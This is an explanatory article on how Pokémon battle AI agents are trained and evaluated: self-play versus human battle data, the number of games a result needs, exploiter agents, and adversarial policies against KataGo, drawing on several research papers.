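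Pokémon would be much harder. OFF-FSP requires the probability of the opponent making each choice, given what the opponent knew, including their own team. Metamon's archive has both sides of each battle, but many of the moves are guesses. OFF-FSP could help a policy deal with familiar moves that opponents now use more often, but it could not show how a new style like Slop plays out if nothing similar is in the records.

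### How many test games a result needs

Comparing records can suggest that a policy will do worse, but only new games can confirm it. Vincent and colleagues provide a method for judging how much can be concluded from a small number of tests. They trained a robot to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, then tested it 50 times in each of two new settings. It succeeded 4 times with another red object on the table and 38 times when the only objects added were other colours.

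The observed success rates are 8% and 76%, but the true rates could be lower. Vincent and colleagues calculate 95% lower confidence bounds of 3.5% and 64.1%. Each bound is roughly the true success rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. If the robot needed to succeed at least 60% of the time, 50 tests would be enough to accept the second setting but not the first.

The bound is valid only if the tests are independent and conditions stay the same. The developer must also choose the number of tests in advance, because stopping after a lucky run would make the result look too good. Ladder games don't fully meet these requirements. Showdown matches players by rating, so a policy that wins its early games then faces stronger opponents, and it may meet the same person several times. Private games against randomly chosen opponents fit the method better.

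Fifty games are enough to distinguish a win rate of 8% from one of 76%, but smaller differences take many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the invented example's drop from 59.5% to 53.5% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 1,070 games against each population. Grigsby and colleagues played at least 400 ladder battles with each policy across four generations, or about 100 per generation. With 100 battles, the standard error of a win rate is 5 points, so a 6-point loss in one generation could easily go unnoticed.

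If the team frequencies are already known, testing against each type separately takes far fewer games. In the example, the whole loss comes from 20% of games changing from type A to type C, so it equals 0.2 times the difference between the policy's win rates against them. With 50 games against each of these types, the estimated loss would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with about 10 points for 50 games against each full population. The win rates for each type can be reused when the mix changes again.

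This shortcut works only if the opponents play each type of team the way current players do. Programs can supply thousands of games with any team the developer chooses, but they may play those teams differently from people. The developer therefore still needs a smaller set of games against current human players to check the estimate.

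## Pokémon: training games made to look unlike human games

Reweighting changes how much each recorded game counts but doesn't add games. The archive of human battles grows every day, but Grigsby and colleagues found that the new battles made no significant difference during one project. Their agents could produce millions of games much sooner by playing each other on a private copy of the Pokémon Showdown server. These games also avoid the guesswork of replay reconstruction.

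No person plays in the synthetic games, so mixing them with human battles changes how often each team and style of play appears in the training data. The policy may then learn to expect the wrong opponents. A developer could try to match the teams and opponents that people meet on the ladder, but that requires knowing what those are. Grigsby and colleagues suggest making the synthetic games so unlike human ones that the policy can't mistake a real battle for one of them. For example, the synthetic team could send out a rare Pokémon first. When a real battle starts with a common one, nothing indicates to the policy that the opponent is synthetic.

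Metamon uses these unusual games as training data. A developer could instead keep unfamiliar games out of training and use them to test whether a policy depends on a false assumption. Grigsby and colleagues tested whether the caution about realistic self-play mattered by training policies on different kinds of added games and comparing their results, especially against people.

### What an opening implies about the opponent

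Metamon's policy takes only the battle so far as input, with no label for whether the opponent is human or synthetic. Training favors whatever worked in games that looked the same up to that point, so the policy's choices depend heavily on how many of those games were synthetic.

Let N_h be the number of human trajectories in the training data and N_s the number of synthetic ones. Let q_h and q_s be the shares of each in which the opponent starts with a particular common lead. If training draws every trajectory equally often, Bayes' rule gives

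P(synthetic | common lead) = N_s × q_s / (N_s × q_s + N_h × q_h).

Metamon's original archive has about 0.95 million human trajectories. Suppose a developer adds 2 million self-play trajectories with perfectly realistic teams, so that q_s equals q_h. The shares cancel, and the chance that the opponent is synthetic is 2 / (2 + 0.95), or 68%. The policy can't infer from a normal opening whether its opponent is human, and it should act as if it is probably playing a program.

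Now suppose the developer adds 4 million trajectories with unusual teams. Only 1% of these start with the common lead, compared with 50% of the human ones (both percentages are invented). The chance that a trajectory starting with that lead is synthetic is now (4 × 0.01) / (4 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.50), or about 8%, even though the developer has added twice as many synthetic games as before.

| Synthetic trajectories added | Share with the common lead | Chance that an opponent with this lead is synthetic |
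|---|---|---|
| 2 million, realistic | 50%, the same as human games | 68% |
| 4 million, unusual | 1% | 8% |
| 4 million, less unusual | 10% | 46% |

The last row shows that this works only if the synthetic games are very unusual. With 4 million of them, the common lead would have to appear in fewer than about 1.3% of the games to keep the chance below 10%.

Wrongly guessing whether the opponent is a person or a program does harm only if the two play differently. Suppose that, in a certain position, people switch Pokémon 60% of the time and the program does so 20% of the time. A policy that saw a 68% chance of facing the program would expect a switch 33% of the time. One that saw an 8% chance would expect a switch 57% of the time, close to the true rate for people. If the program had learned to switch as often as people do, both policies would expect the same rate.

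Clues during the battle can correct the policy's guess about whether its opponent is human or synthetic, just as they can correct outdated expectations about teams, so realistic self-play should cause the most harm early. A switch in this position is three times as likely from a person, and two such clues would cut the chance that the opponent is synthetic from 68% to 19%. Grigsby and colleagues also limit their aim to the first few turns, when they want the policy's estimate of the opponent's team and strategy to stay the same. They don't suggest that unusual teams keep human and synthetic opponents distinguishable for a whole battle.

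### The Variety and Replay team sets

The rare lead is only an example. For the actual training games, Grigsby and colleagues used their Variety Set, which has 1,000 computer-generated teams for each tier of each generation, designed to be as diverse as possible. Agents from many stages of the project played each other with these teams. The games were meant to protect the policy's expectations of people, cover situations missing from the reconstructed battles, and teach the policy how often attacks miss or have extra effects. Unusual teams can teach miss rates because an attack's chance of missing doesn't depend on whether people would use the team.

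The Replay Set is much closer to human play. It approximates top players' teams by taking the details shown in their replays and filling in the rest. Grigsby and colleagues used it for most of their later tests between programs and for the realistic self-play games described below.

The paper doesn't report how often a Variety team opens like a human one, so the real value of q_s is unknown. The lead is also only one clue. A Variety team might start with a common Pokémon but give it a move that people never use, and the policy could detect this later.

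Before the Variety Set supplied training games, Grigsby and colleagues used it to test how policies trained on human battles handled unfamiliar teams, by having the policies play against six scripted opponents. Once a policy has trained on a million games with those teams, they are no longer unfamiliar, so its score on them mixes general skill with practice on the test material. Keeping some teams out of training would allow unusual games to be used for both training and testing.

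### Training the SynRL policies

The policies trained partly on synthetic games are called SyntheticRL, or SynRL. Each has 200 million parameters, as many as the large policy trained only on human battles.

| Policy | Human trajectories | Self-play trajectories | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynRL-V0 | 0.95 million | 1 million with Variety teams, in Generations 1 and 3 | From scratch |
| SynRL-V1 | 0.95 million | V0's, plus 1 million with Variety teams in Generations 2 and 4 | From scratch |
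| SynRL-V1+SelfPlay | 0.95 million | V1's, plus 2 million with Replay teams | Continued from V1 |
| SynRL-V1++ | 0.95 million | V1's, plus 2 million with Variety teams | Continued from V1 |
| SynRL-V2 | 1.05 million | The same as V1++ | From scratch, with a different method |

For V1+SelfPlay, SynRL-V1 played recent versions of itself with Replay teams until the whole dataset reached 5 million trajectories. Training then resumed for 200,000 steps (updates of the network's weights). The dataset is close to the realistic case in the calculation above. It also contains V1's 2 million Variety trajectories, but if few of those have normal openings, they hardly change the 68%.

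V1++ started from the same policy and received the same number of extra trajectories. These came from games with Variety teams and, according to Grigsby and colleagues, included opponents trained by behaviour cloning. Both datasets also used better guesses for the actions that spectators couldn't see.

From V0 to V1++, the training method copied a recorded action only if its estimated return was better than the policy's average, and also pushed the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated return. The second part risks favoring actions that the data doesn't support. Grigsby and colleagues tried the combination on smaller policies trained on human battles before using it at this size.

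V2 dropped that push and kept only the filter on recorded actions. Its network also estimates returns by assigning probabilities to 96 values spaced evenly from −110 to 110, instead of producing a single number. The estimates became more accurate, and the filter rejected many more actions. That may be useful, because most of the dataset now came from players and programs at a beginner or intermediate level. V2 also trained on 50,000 new human battles from January to March 2025.

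Some of those new battles involved Metamon's own agents using normal teams on the public ladder, which is the kind of game the Variety Set was meant to avoid. These games were too few to matter much. The published records of the earlier policies and the scripted player add up to roughly 3,000 ladder games, so agents were the opponents in at most about 0.3% of V2's human trajectories.

### V1+SelfPlay beats V1 but not people

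V1+SelfPlay was clearly better than the original V1 in matches between the two. Grigsby and colleagues also trained V1 for another 200,000 steps on its old dataset to check whether extra training alone would have the same effect.

| Win rate against the original V1 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1+SelfPlay | 63.6% | 59.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| V1 with equal extra training | 50.0% | 53.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |

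Each figure comes from 500 games, so its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. V1+SelfPlay is at least four standard errors above 50% in every generation, while the control is within two standard errors of 50%. The new data therefore caused nearly all of the improvement. The control kept the older guesses for unseen actions, but better guesses had made no clear difference to offline reinforcement learning.

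Grigsby and colleagues describe the improvement against people as inconsistent. After watching the model's battles, they concluded that "the model believes it is playing SynRL-V1". This is what we would expect from the 68% calculation, but they don't report a measurement of it.

V1+SelfPlay also did better against one of the two outside programs in the paper, so it is less likely to have learned only to exploit V1's particular mistakes. It may have learned both generally useful play and play that works better against programs than against people. To separate the two, a developer could test the policy against V1 and against a clone of human players, using the same teams for both. A larger improvement against V1 than against the clone would support the idea that the policy had adapted to opponents that play like itself.

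*PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports a similar gap between self-play and human results in another official Pokémon format, VGC. It rates teams by having a program trained through self-play play them against each other. Most of the highest-rated teams had already done well in human tournaments, so the ratings had some value. But one team's plan relied on surprising people, and the program neither discovered that advantage nor fell for it. The paper calls a self-play rating "at best a weak prior" for how a team will do against people. The ratings are for teams rather than policies, but using a pool of programs to judge either one has the same weakness.

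### Ratings on the human ladder

The best of these policies, V2, reached a GXE of 77%, 68%, 64% and 66% in Generations 1 to 4 of OU, according to UT-Austin-RPL. The large policy trained only on human battles ranged from 41% to 58%. Grigsby and colleagues estimate that V2 was in the top tenth of active usernames in every generation. Many people play under several usernames, so this doesn't quite mean the top tenth of players. In Generation 1, V2 peaked at 31st on the global ladder and V1 at 46th.

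V2's Generation 1 rating had earlier settled higher, at a GXE of 79.9% and a Glicko-1 rating of 1761 ± 35, after more than 100 battles. Until then, Grigsby and colleagues had avoided the tournament that put strong players on new accounts. Once they stopped, V2's rating fell over the next 100 games, because losing to a low-rated account lowers a player's rating more than losing to a high-rated one. They published the final rating, which is the more cautious choice.

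The drop in GXE from 79.9% to 77% is no larger than one rating deviation, which is 35 points. Moving the Glicko-1 rating down or up by that much changes the GXE to about 77% or 83%. The tournament is a good explanation for the drop, but luck could also have caused it.

This matters for comparing V1+SelfPlay with V1++. Grigsby and colleagues say that the tournament affected V1++ as well as V2 in Generation 1, but they don't list V1+SelfPlay among the affected policies. The policies played on different dates, and ladder conditions changed between those dates.

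The win–loss records show how little evidence there is for separating the policies.

| Ladder games, wins–losses | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 107–64 | 76–52 | 82–74 | 83–61 | 58% |
| V1+SelfPlay | 65–38 | 51–30 | 80–71 | 64–56 | 57% |
| V1++ | 72–52 | 37–24 | 48–32 | 68–53 | 58% |
| V2 | 148–95 | 75–40 | 76–53 | 68–48 | 61% |

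V1+SelfPlay won a larger share of its games than V1++ in Generations 1 and 2 and a smaller share in Generations 3 and 4. Each difference is at most about one standard error. Matchmaking also hides differences, so these records can't show that the two policies are equally good. Ratings correct for matchmaking, but luck in the same games still affects them.

Even with randomly chosen opponents, it would take about 1,500 games per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between win rates near 60%. V1+SelfPlay played 455 and V1++ played 386. The large gain against V1 did not produce an equally clear gain against people, but these results don't show that realistic self-play made the policy worse.

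### How much the unusual games helped

Ratings from games between Metamon's agents give a rough idea of what the Variety games contributed. UT-Austin-RPL had the agents play on a private ladder and calculated each agent's GXE relative to the others. These ratings have no connection to the human ladder. The figures below are for sample teams written by human experts.

| GXE among agents | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
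|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large policy, human battles only | 25% | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| V0 | 41% | 38% | 48% | 40% |
| V1 | 43% | 39% | 42% | 46% |
| V1++ | 43% | 47% | 41% | 45% |
| V2 | 50% | 59% | 55% | 55% |

V0's synthetic training games covered only Generations 1 and 3. Its rating was 16 points higher than the large policy's in Generation 1 and 9 points higher in Generation 3, but only 3 points and 1 point higher in the other two generations. A second set of ratings, using teams from recent replays, shows almost the same pattern. V0 also used a different training method, but it did so in all four generations, so the synthetic games are the most likely reason that most of the improvement was in Generations 1 and 3.

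V1, the next version, had less consistent results. It added games for Generations 2 and 4, and gained 6 points in Generation 4 but only 1 in Generation 2. It was also 6 points weaker than V0 in Generation 3. On the human ladder, V0 had a higher win rate than the large policy in every generation, with no sign of a larger gain in Generations 1 and 3. The ladder samples are small, though, and matchmaking affects them.

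Adding another 2 million Variety trajectories to make V1++ did little outside Generation 2. V2 then improved by 7 to 14 points with the same synthetic data, so its advantage must come from the new human battles, training from scratch and the new training method. V2's success shows that a policy can play well against people after training on four times as many unusual trajectories as human ones, but not that unusual games are better than realistic ones.

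### Team realism and opponent variety changed together

Comparing V1+SelfPlay with V1++ comes closest to testing the idea directly, because both started from the same policy and received the same amount of new data. But their added games differ in opponents as well as teams.

| | Opponents are recent versions of V1 | Opponents are more varied |
|---|---|---|
| Replay teams | V1+SelfPlay | No policy |
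| Variety teams | No policy | V1++ |

If V1++ is better against people, its unusual teams may have stopped the policy from confusing people with programs, as intended. Or the teams may not have mattered, and the policy may have benefited from meeting opponents with different habits. The cloned opponents also imitate people, so a policy that trains against them may learn something about human play directly, even with strange teams.

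Training the two missing policies would help separate these explanations. If team realism is what matters, a policy trained on games between copies of V1 with Variety teams should do about as well against people as V1++. If opponent variety matters more, the other new policy, trained with Replay teams against many kinds of opponent, should do better. Both may matter, or varied opponents may help only when the teams are unusual. All four policies would need the same number of further training steps. The paper gives 200,000 for V1+SelfPlay but no figure for V1++.

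Some evidence suggests that opponent variety matters. The project's later datasets combine several team sets with large pools of agents, and UT-Austin-RPL attributes almost all of Metamon's improvement to large and diverse collections of games between agents. The later policies' success also suggests that realistic teams don't always do serious harm, since they were part of the mix. But these policies differ from earlier ones in many other ways, so their success doesn't replace the missing experiment.

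The calculation with Bayes' rule also suggests that the two factors interact. Realistic games are harmful only when the synthetic opponents play differently from people, because otherwise mistaking one for the other would do no harm. Varied opponents might reduce the harm even with realistic teams, because the policy could no longer rely on one program's habits, but they would still cause errors if their average play differed from people's.

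### MDP ambiguity

A related problem occurs in offline meta-learning. In meta-learning, an agent trains on several environments so that it can quickly work out which kind it is in and act accordingly, but the training data can fail to show the agent how to tell them apart. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) call this MDP ambiguity in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, describes an environment by its states, the available actions, the chance of each action leading to each new state, and the rewards.

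Dorfman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two recorded paths, one to a reward at a blue circle and the other to a reward at a yellow circle. The paths may come from two environments with one reward each, or from a single environment with both rewards. If no path visits both circles, the records fit either explanation. An agent that adopts the wrong one won't learn to search. It might go to the blue circle, find nothing, and fail to conclude that the reward must be at the yellow one.

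They call data from two environments ambiguous if a single environment could have produced both sets of records, with the agent behaving differently in each. Even unlimited data of the same kind won't remove the ambiguity. They also give a condition that is enough to rule it out. For every pair of environments, some action in some state must lead to different rewards or different next states, and the data from both environments must include that action in that state. In the example, a visit to the blue circle in each environment would remove the ambiguity, because only one visit would earn a reward.

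One remedy is to collect data so that agents in different environments visit the same informative places. If the environments differ only in their rewards, a developer can instead take a path recorded in one environment and recalculate its rewards under the rules of another. The data would then also include the path to the blue circle with no reward at the end, without an agent having to repeat it.

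The comparison with Pokémon works because Grigsby and colleagues treat the opponent as part of the environment. Each opponent and team is then a separate MDP, and the policy has to infer which one it faces. V1+SelfPlay went wrong because of how often synthetic opponents appeared in its data, not because the data was ambiguous. Human and synthetic opponents appeared in the same kinds of position, where they could respond differently, so the data contained the information needed to tell them apart. But the policy started with a strong prior that its opponent was a program, and it needed evidence to overcome that prior.

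Unusual teams make the data more ambiguous. Suppose people always used common leads and synthetic opponents always used rare ones. The records would then fit two kinds of opponent, but also a single kind that plays like a person after a common lead and like a program after a rare one. The data couldn't distinguish these explanations. This doesn't matter for a normal human battle, because both predict human play after a common lead. It does matter for the agent looking for the blue or yellow circle, because the two explanations require different behaviour in the situation it will face.

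The Pokémon case differs from Dorfman and colleagues' setting in other ways too. They assume that all environments have the same starting states, whereas an unusual lead deliberately changes the starting state. The two kinds of game also overlap if some synthetic games begin with the common lead. At the invented rate of 1%, 4 million trajectories would include 40,000 such games, which would give the policy some chance to learn the difference.

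The problem would stay hidden until a person brought an unusual team. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rare Pokémon leads in 0.1% of human games and 1% of the 4 million synthetic ones. When an opponent led with it, a policy would estimate about a 98% chance that the opponent was synthetic, even though every opponent on the public ladder might be human. It would then prepare for a program's habits when facing the human players who are hardest to predict.

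Grigsby and colleagues saw their agents sometimes make nonsensical decisions in long battles, especially against rare teams or uncommon strategies. They attribute this to errors that build up as a battle moves away from familiar situations, which could happen even if the agents weren't confused about who the opponent is. The Variety games may even have reduced the problem by giving the policies practice against strange teams. Comparing V1 with the large policy trained only on human battles, in games where a clone of human players uses rare leads, would show whether the extra practice outweighs the wrong expectation.

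## Pokémon agents against unfamiliar teams and live opponents

In the SynRL experiment, realistic self-play made a policy clearly better against its earlier version, but the benefit against people was uncertain. An agent can do worse against new opponents because it has had too little practice with the teams in play, because an opponent has found a habit to exploit, or because current players don't behave as it expects. Different tests reveal these problems.

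| Opponent | Teams | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Familiar | 60% |
| The same program | Unfamiliar | 45% |
| Program trained to beat the agent | Familiar | 5% |
| People on the ladder | Familiar | 50% |

The agent faces the same ordinary program in both tests, so the drop from 60% to 45% suggests that its training didn't cover some of the teams. The agent has practised with the teams used in the 5% test, so that score shows it has a habit opponents can exploit. The 50% score against people is harder to interpret because they may be better players than the program. A poor fit to live players is a more likely explanation if changes that help the agent against programs don't help it against people, or if it often fails to anticipate what people do.

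Together, three evaluations from 2025 and 2026 cover these problems. VGC-Bench varies the teams and trains exploiters, the PokéAgent Challenge had programs play each other, and PokaiTrainer played people on the public ladder. None of them relies on hand-written edge cases, which researchers have used for the cooking game Overcooked.

### Training on 1, 4, 16 or 64 teams

In VGC, each player brings six Pokémon, picks four of them for the battle and has two on the field at a time. Many tournaments use open team sheets, which show both players almost everything about the opposing team except its exact stats. Records of battles with open team sheets therefore need much less guesswork than Metamon's. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 700,000 of these records and trained a model to imitate the players, then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against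 itself or its earlier versions.

The researchers trained agents on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. In every training game, each side drew a team at random from the set. The researchers repeated this five times with different teams, then had the strongest kind of agent from each set size play the others, with 1,000 games for each pairing. One test used only the team that all four agents had trained on, and the other used 72 teams that none of them had met during reinforcement learning.

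| Teams in training | Win rate against the one-team agent, familiar team | Win rate against the one-team agent, unfamiliar teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.1% | 59.5% |
| 16 | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 30.2% | 66.9% |

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The one-team agent is much better with its own team and clearly worse with unfamiliar ones. The 64-team agent also beats the 16-team agent with unfamiliar teams, winning 56.4% of games, but wins only 35.6% with the familiar team.

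All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with more teams practiced less with each one. With 64 teams, a particular pairing comes up about once in 4,096 games, while the one-team agent plays the same pairing every time. The one-team agent's advantage may therefore come partly from extra practice, and the 64-team agent might catch up with more training.

Which agent is better depends on how common the familiar team is. If both players used that team in a fraction f of games and unfamiliar teams in the rest, the 64-team agent would win 30.2f + 66.9(1 − f) percent of its games against the specialist. The two agents would be evenly matched at f = 0.46. Few real populations have a single team that common on both sides, so the 64-team agent would usually be better.

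However, the test gives both sides unfamiliar teams. A player at a VGC tournament keeps one team and meets many others, and a developer can likewise choose a team that the agent knows well. In that situation, the agent's performance with a familiar team against unfamiliar ones matters most, but neither test measures it.

Some of the 72 teams were also more familiar than others. Angliss and colleagues scored the similarity of teams from 0 to 1, counting shared Pokémon and their items, moves and other details. The average similarity between training and test teams was 0.51 to 0.56, but the closest pairs scored about 0.95. All four agents had started from a model trained to imitate human players, who may have used some of the test teams. The results are good evidence that practice with more teams helps, but they probably understate how badly an agent would do with a completely new kind of team.

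### Exploiters that win almost every game

Angliss and colleagues also trained exploiters, which practise against one fixed agent to find the best way to beat it. An earlier version of *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used training sets of 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. Each exploiter began as a copy of the human clone. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against each of the four agents.

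The 2026 version repeated the test with the new agents, using the team from the one-team setting every time. Almost all the exploiters again reached about 100%. The one-team agent did noticeably better than the others against exploiters that started from random network weights, but those that started from the human clone beat it easily.

If both sides have the same team, an agent with no exploitable habits would win at least half its games in the long run, even against an opponent that knew its exact policy. A win rate near zero is far below that. The one-team agent's losses can't be due to unfamiliar teams, because it had trained only on that team.

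Ordinary matches between agents can easily hide weaknesses of this kind. In the 2025 version's one-team setting, an agent trained against its own past versions won 83 of 100 games against a similar agent that had started from the human clone. The second agent won 83 of 100 against a third, trained against a calculated mix of earlier agents. The third then won 62 of 100 against the first. When results form a rock-paper-scissors pattern like this, an agent near the top of the ratings may still lose badly to a particular opponent.

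The exploiters are a much harsher test than the ladder because they show what a determined opponent could do with unlimited practice. If a step is one decision and a battle lasts 5 to 20 turns, 3 million steps are roughly 150,000 battles or more. No person on the ladder will play the same agent that often, but anyone who can download an agent can train an exploiter against it and may then be able to copy the exploiter's strategy.

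Angliss and colleagues also had three testers each play five games in a row against the one-team agent. The testers were told to look for a way to exploit it and could take as much time as they wanted. The agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced player, who was one of the paper's authors. It also beat Aaron Traylor, a former regional champion, at least once. The testers found that the agent began well but played noticeably worse in certain situations, and that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games.

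The researchers call the trial "intentionally anecdotal". Winning two games out of five is consistent with a true win rate from about 5% to 85%. The trial is more useful for showing that people can find weaknesses in a few games than for estimating the agent's strength. It also took place in the setting where the agent was strongest, so it gives no information about unfamiliar teams.

### The same problem in Go

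An agent can have exploitable habits even if it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the Go program that Shin and colleagues used to judge professional moves. Each adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. While searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

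The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo fails to protect the ring before the adversary can capture it. The adversary otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it. Human experts can still learn the trick and use it to beat KataGo.

The VGC exploiters use the same basic method, but against agents that strong human players could already beat. Their results don't show whether they play well in general or, like the KataGo adversary, only against their target. In both games, training against copies of themselves seems to have left the target agents with weaknesses that a specially trained opponent could find.

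In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions based on the attack. The updated KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing as the defence, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

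They then alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the updated KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 81% of its games against KataGo at a moderate search setting. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo. They also replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, and the ring attack still worked.

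Adding an exploiter's games to the training data may therefore protect a Pokémon agent only from that exploiter. To test the updated agent, a developer needs to train an exploiter against it from scratch, or at least train an existing one further. However, Tseng and colleagues found that deeper search and repeated training made some attacks harder.

### The PokéAgent Challenge and its private opponents

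The PokéAgent Challenge, which Karten and colleagues ran for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, tested agents against a wider range of programs. Agents battled in Generation 1 OU and Generation 9 OU, and a separate contest involved playing through a Pokémon adventure game. The battles took place on a separate Showdown server for AI agents to avoid disturbing human players.

Participants could practise on the server from July to October. In the qualifying round they played about 35,000 battles in two weeks, and eight teams in each format went on to a knockout tournament. Each match lasted until one side had won 50 battles.

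The organisers also entered their own agents. They released some for participants to study and train against, but kept several of the strongest private until the competition ended. Many entries finished just above the best public agent, while the few that could compete with the private ones ranked well above the rest. This may be because some teams tuned their agents to beat the public opponents. But many teams had started from those public agents, so small general improvements would have led to the same ranking.

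Private opponents make it harder to tune an agent to particular rivals, though participants could still meet them on the practice server. They also don't guarantee variety. Many of the organisers' agents came from the Metamon project, and entrants who built on the public reinforcement learning agents took 13 of the 16 tournament places. An agent could therefore do well by learning habits that agents derived from Metamon share.

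FoulPlay, one of the few independent programs, won the Generation 9 final 50 to 14 but qualified only eighth in Generation 1. It searches through possible moves and estimates the opponent's hidden details from usage statistics, public teams and replays. When the metagame changes, a developer could update those data without retraining a neural network, but might still need to adjust the search for new strategies.

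### Training for a competition between programs

PA-Agent, the Generation 1 winner, trained first on Metamon's human battles and then on games between models. Over six rounds, its developers cut the share of human data from 100% to 10% to reduce the influence of human players' poor decisions. They also tested possible teams against more than 50 line-ups and kept those that won over 60% of the time.

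Training on 10% human data suited the competition. If human and synthetic games had similar openings, the policy would start a battle acting as if there were a 90% chance that its opponent was a program. That was correct on the competition server but would be wrong on the public ladder. PA-Agent's choice of teams may also have worked well mainly because its opponents were programs.

PA-Agent beat 4thLesson by 50 to 28 in the final. 4thLesson was built by training SynRL-V2 further on 1.3 to 1.4 million games between programs. Most of the games used one set of teams drawn from modern replays, and about 130,000 used a later set. The policy practiced with more recent teams, but programs still chose the moves, so it could have learned what those teams can do without learning how people now play them.

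The developers also changed the training algorithm and part of the network, so 4thLesson's success doesn't show how much the newer teams helped. To find out, they could train two copies of SynRL-V2 in the same way, one with old teams and one with modern ones, and test both against current players.

### What a rating among programs leaves out

PA-Agent's GXE of 80.35% in the qualifying round is relative to the other AI agents on the server, not to people. Programs may share weaknesses that people don't have, or play badly against a strategy that people already know how to answer. The entries also kept the same policies while Karten and colleagues evaluated them, whereas people can change their teams and habits after a few losses.

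Karten and colleagues also published estimates of how several Metamon models did against people, which are more relevant to the public ladder.

| GXE against people, OU | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynRL-V2 | 77% | 68% | 64% | 66% | – |
| Abra | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| Kadabra3 | 80% | – | – | – | 64% |
| Kakuna | 82% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 71% |

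Abra was the best public agent in Generation 9 during the competition, and many of the qualifying entries started from it. It had only an even chance of beating a randomly chosen person on the ladder, so finishing slightly above Abra among programs would be weak evidence that an agent could beat experienced people. Kadabra3, one of the private opponents, came second in the Generation 9 qualifier and had a GXE of 64% against people.

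Agents that do well against programs can still do well against people. Kadabra3 came first in the Generation 1 qualifier and also did well on the human ladder. Kakuna, which Metamon's developers released after the competition, did better still in both competition formats. But its ratings in Generations 2 to 4 were within 2 points of SynRL-V2's, even though it trained on a much larger collection of games. Differences that small could be due to chance or to changes in who was on the ladder, so it is unclear whether the extra training helped against people in those generations.

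### Two PokaiTrainer runs on the human ladder

*PokaiTrainer* tested a VGC agent on the public ladder in 2026. The agent first learned to imitate human play from 122,804 games, then improved through self-play with 663 teams that players had posted publicly. On each turn, it looks ahead through possible moves by both sides and calculates a mix of actions that should be hard to exploit.

Two versions of the agent used the same neural network, but one searched more deeply and took longer to choose each move. Each version played 75 best-of-three sets from a new account. Opponents had an average Elo rating of about 1,320 and did not know they were playing a program.

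| | Standard search | Deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per decision | 2.7 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Sets, wins–losses | 44–31 | 45–30 |
| Games, wins–losses | 95–84 | 98–77 |
| GXE after the run | 73.7% | 71.9% |

The deeper version had won 59.6% of 256 internal games against the standard one. It had no noticeable advantage against people on the ladder, where it won only one more set than the standard version and had a slightly lower GXE.

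But the runs were too short to rule out an advantage. By the Elo formula, winning 59.6% of games corresponds to a lead of about 68 rating points. With the same lead against people, the deeper version would have won about 62.5% of its games, compared with the standard version's 53.1%. It won 56.0%. The difference between the two versions has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results are compatible with both no advantage and the full 68-point lead. An 80% chance of detecting the expected improvement would have required about 425 games per version, and each played fewer than 180.

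Matchmaking also blurs the difference in win rates. The GXE figures correct for this, but they come from the same small number of games.

A third run tested whether better teams would help. The first two runs used 16 teams chosen for variety, many with only average self-play ratings. In the third, the agent used top-rated teams with the deeper search and won 80 of 142 sets (56.3%). Higher internal ratings again did not lead to an improvement on the ladder. Luck could have hidden an improvement, though, because the agent won 52 of its first 81 sets in that run but only 28 of the remaining 61.

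### Looking for the reason behind the ladder results

Records of individual decisions can show where an agent fails to predict human players. To save time, PokaiTrainer considers a list of at most 16 combinations of actions for the opponent's two active Pokémon. In ladder games, the list included the combination the opponent chose in only 64% of the turns that could be checked. When each Pokémon is considered separately, the list included the chosen action 97% of the time, but it often lacked the right combination.

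This suggests a poor fit to live players, but a list of 16 might miss just as many combinations in self-play. Comparing the two rates would show how much of the problem is specific to people. A longer list also didn't make the agent stronger in internal tests with the same amount of computing. The agent is also known to overestimate its chances early in a battle, but it does this in both self-play and ladder games, so a difference between programs and people is an unlikely cause.

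PokaiTrainer's developer also looked for exploitable habits in the agent. He replaced its method for choosing a mix of actions with a simpler search method, and the two versions were about equal when they played each other. He then tested both against an opponent that could see the agent's action probabilities and the hidden choice of Pokémon. This opponent won 83.6% of games against the simpler version but only 49.6% against the original, a difference that matches between the two versions had not revealed.

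The result depends on the agent choosing randomly according to its calculated mix of actions. When it always chose the most likely action, the informed opponent won 77.7% of the time. On the ladder, the agent used a setting between these extremes, against which the informed opponent won 52.3% of the time. But the informed opponent relied on PokaiTrainer's own estimates and shortlists of moves. A trained exploiter like those in VGC-Bench might find mistakes in those estimates, so this test can't rule out serious weaknesses.

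Ladder players showed no sign of finding such a weakness within a set. Across the three runs, the agent won 53.4% of first games, 50.5% of second games and 61.8% of third games. These opponents played it at most three times in a row and had no reason to suspect a program, while the VGC-Bench testers played five games and were told to look for weaknesses.

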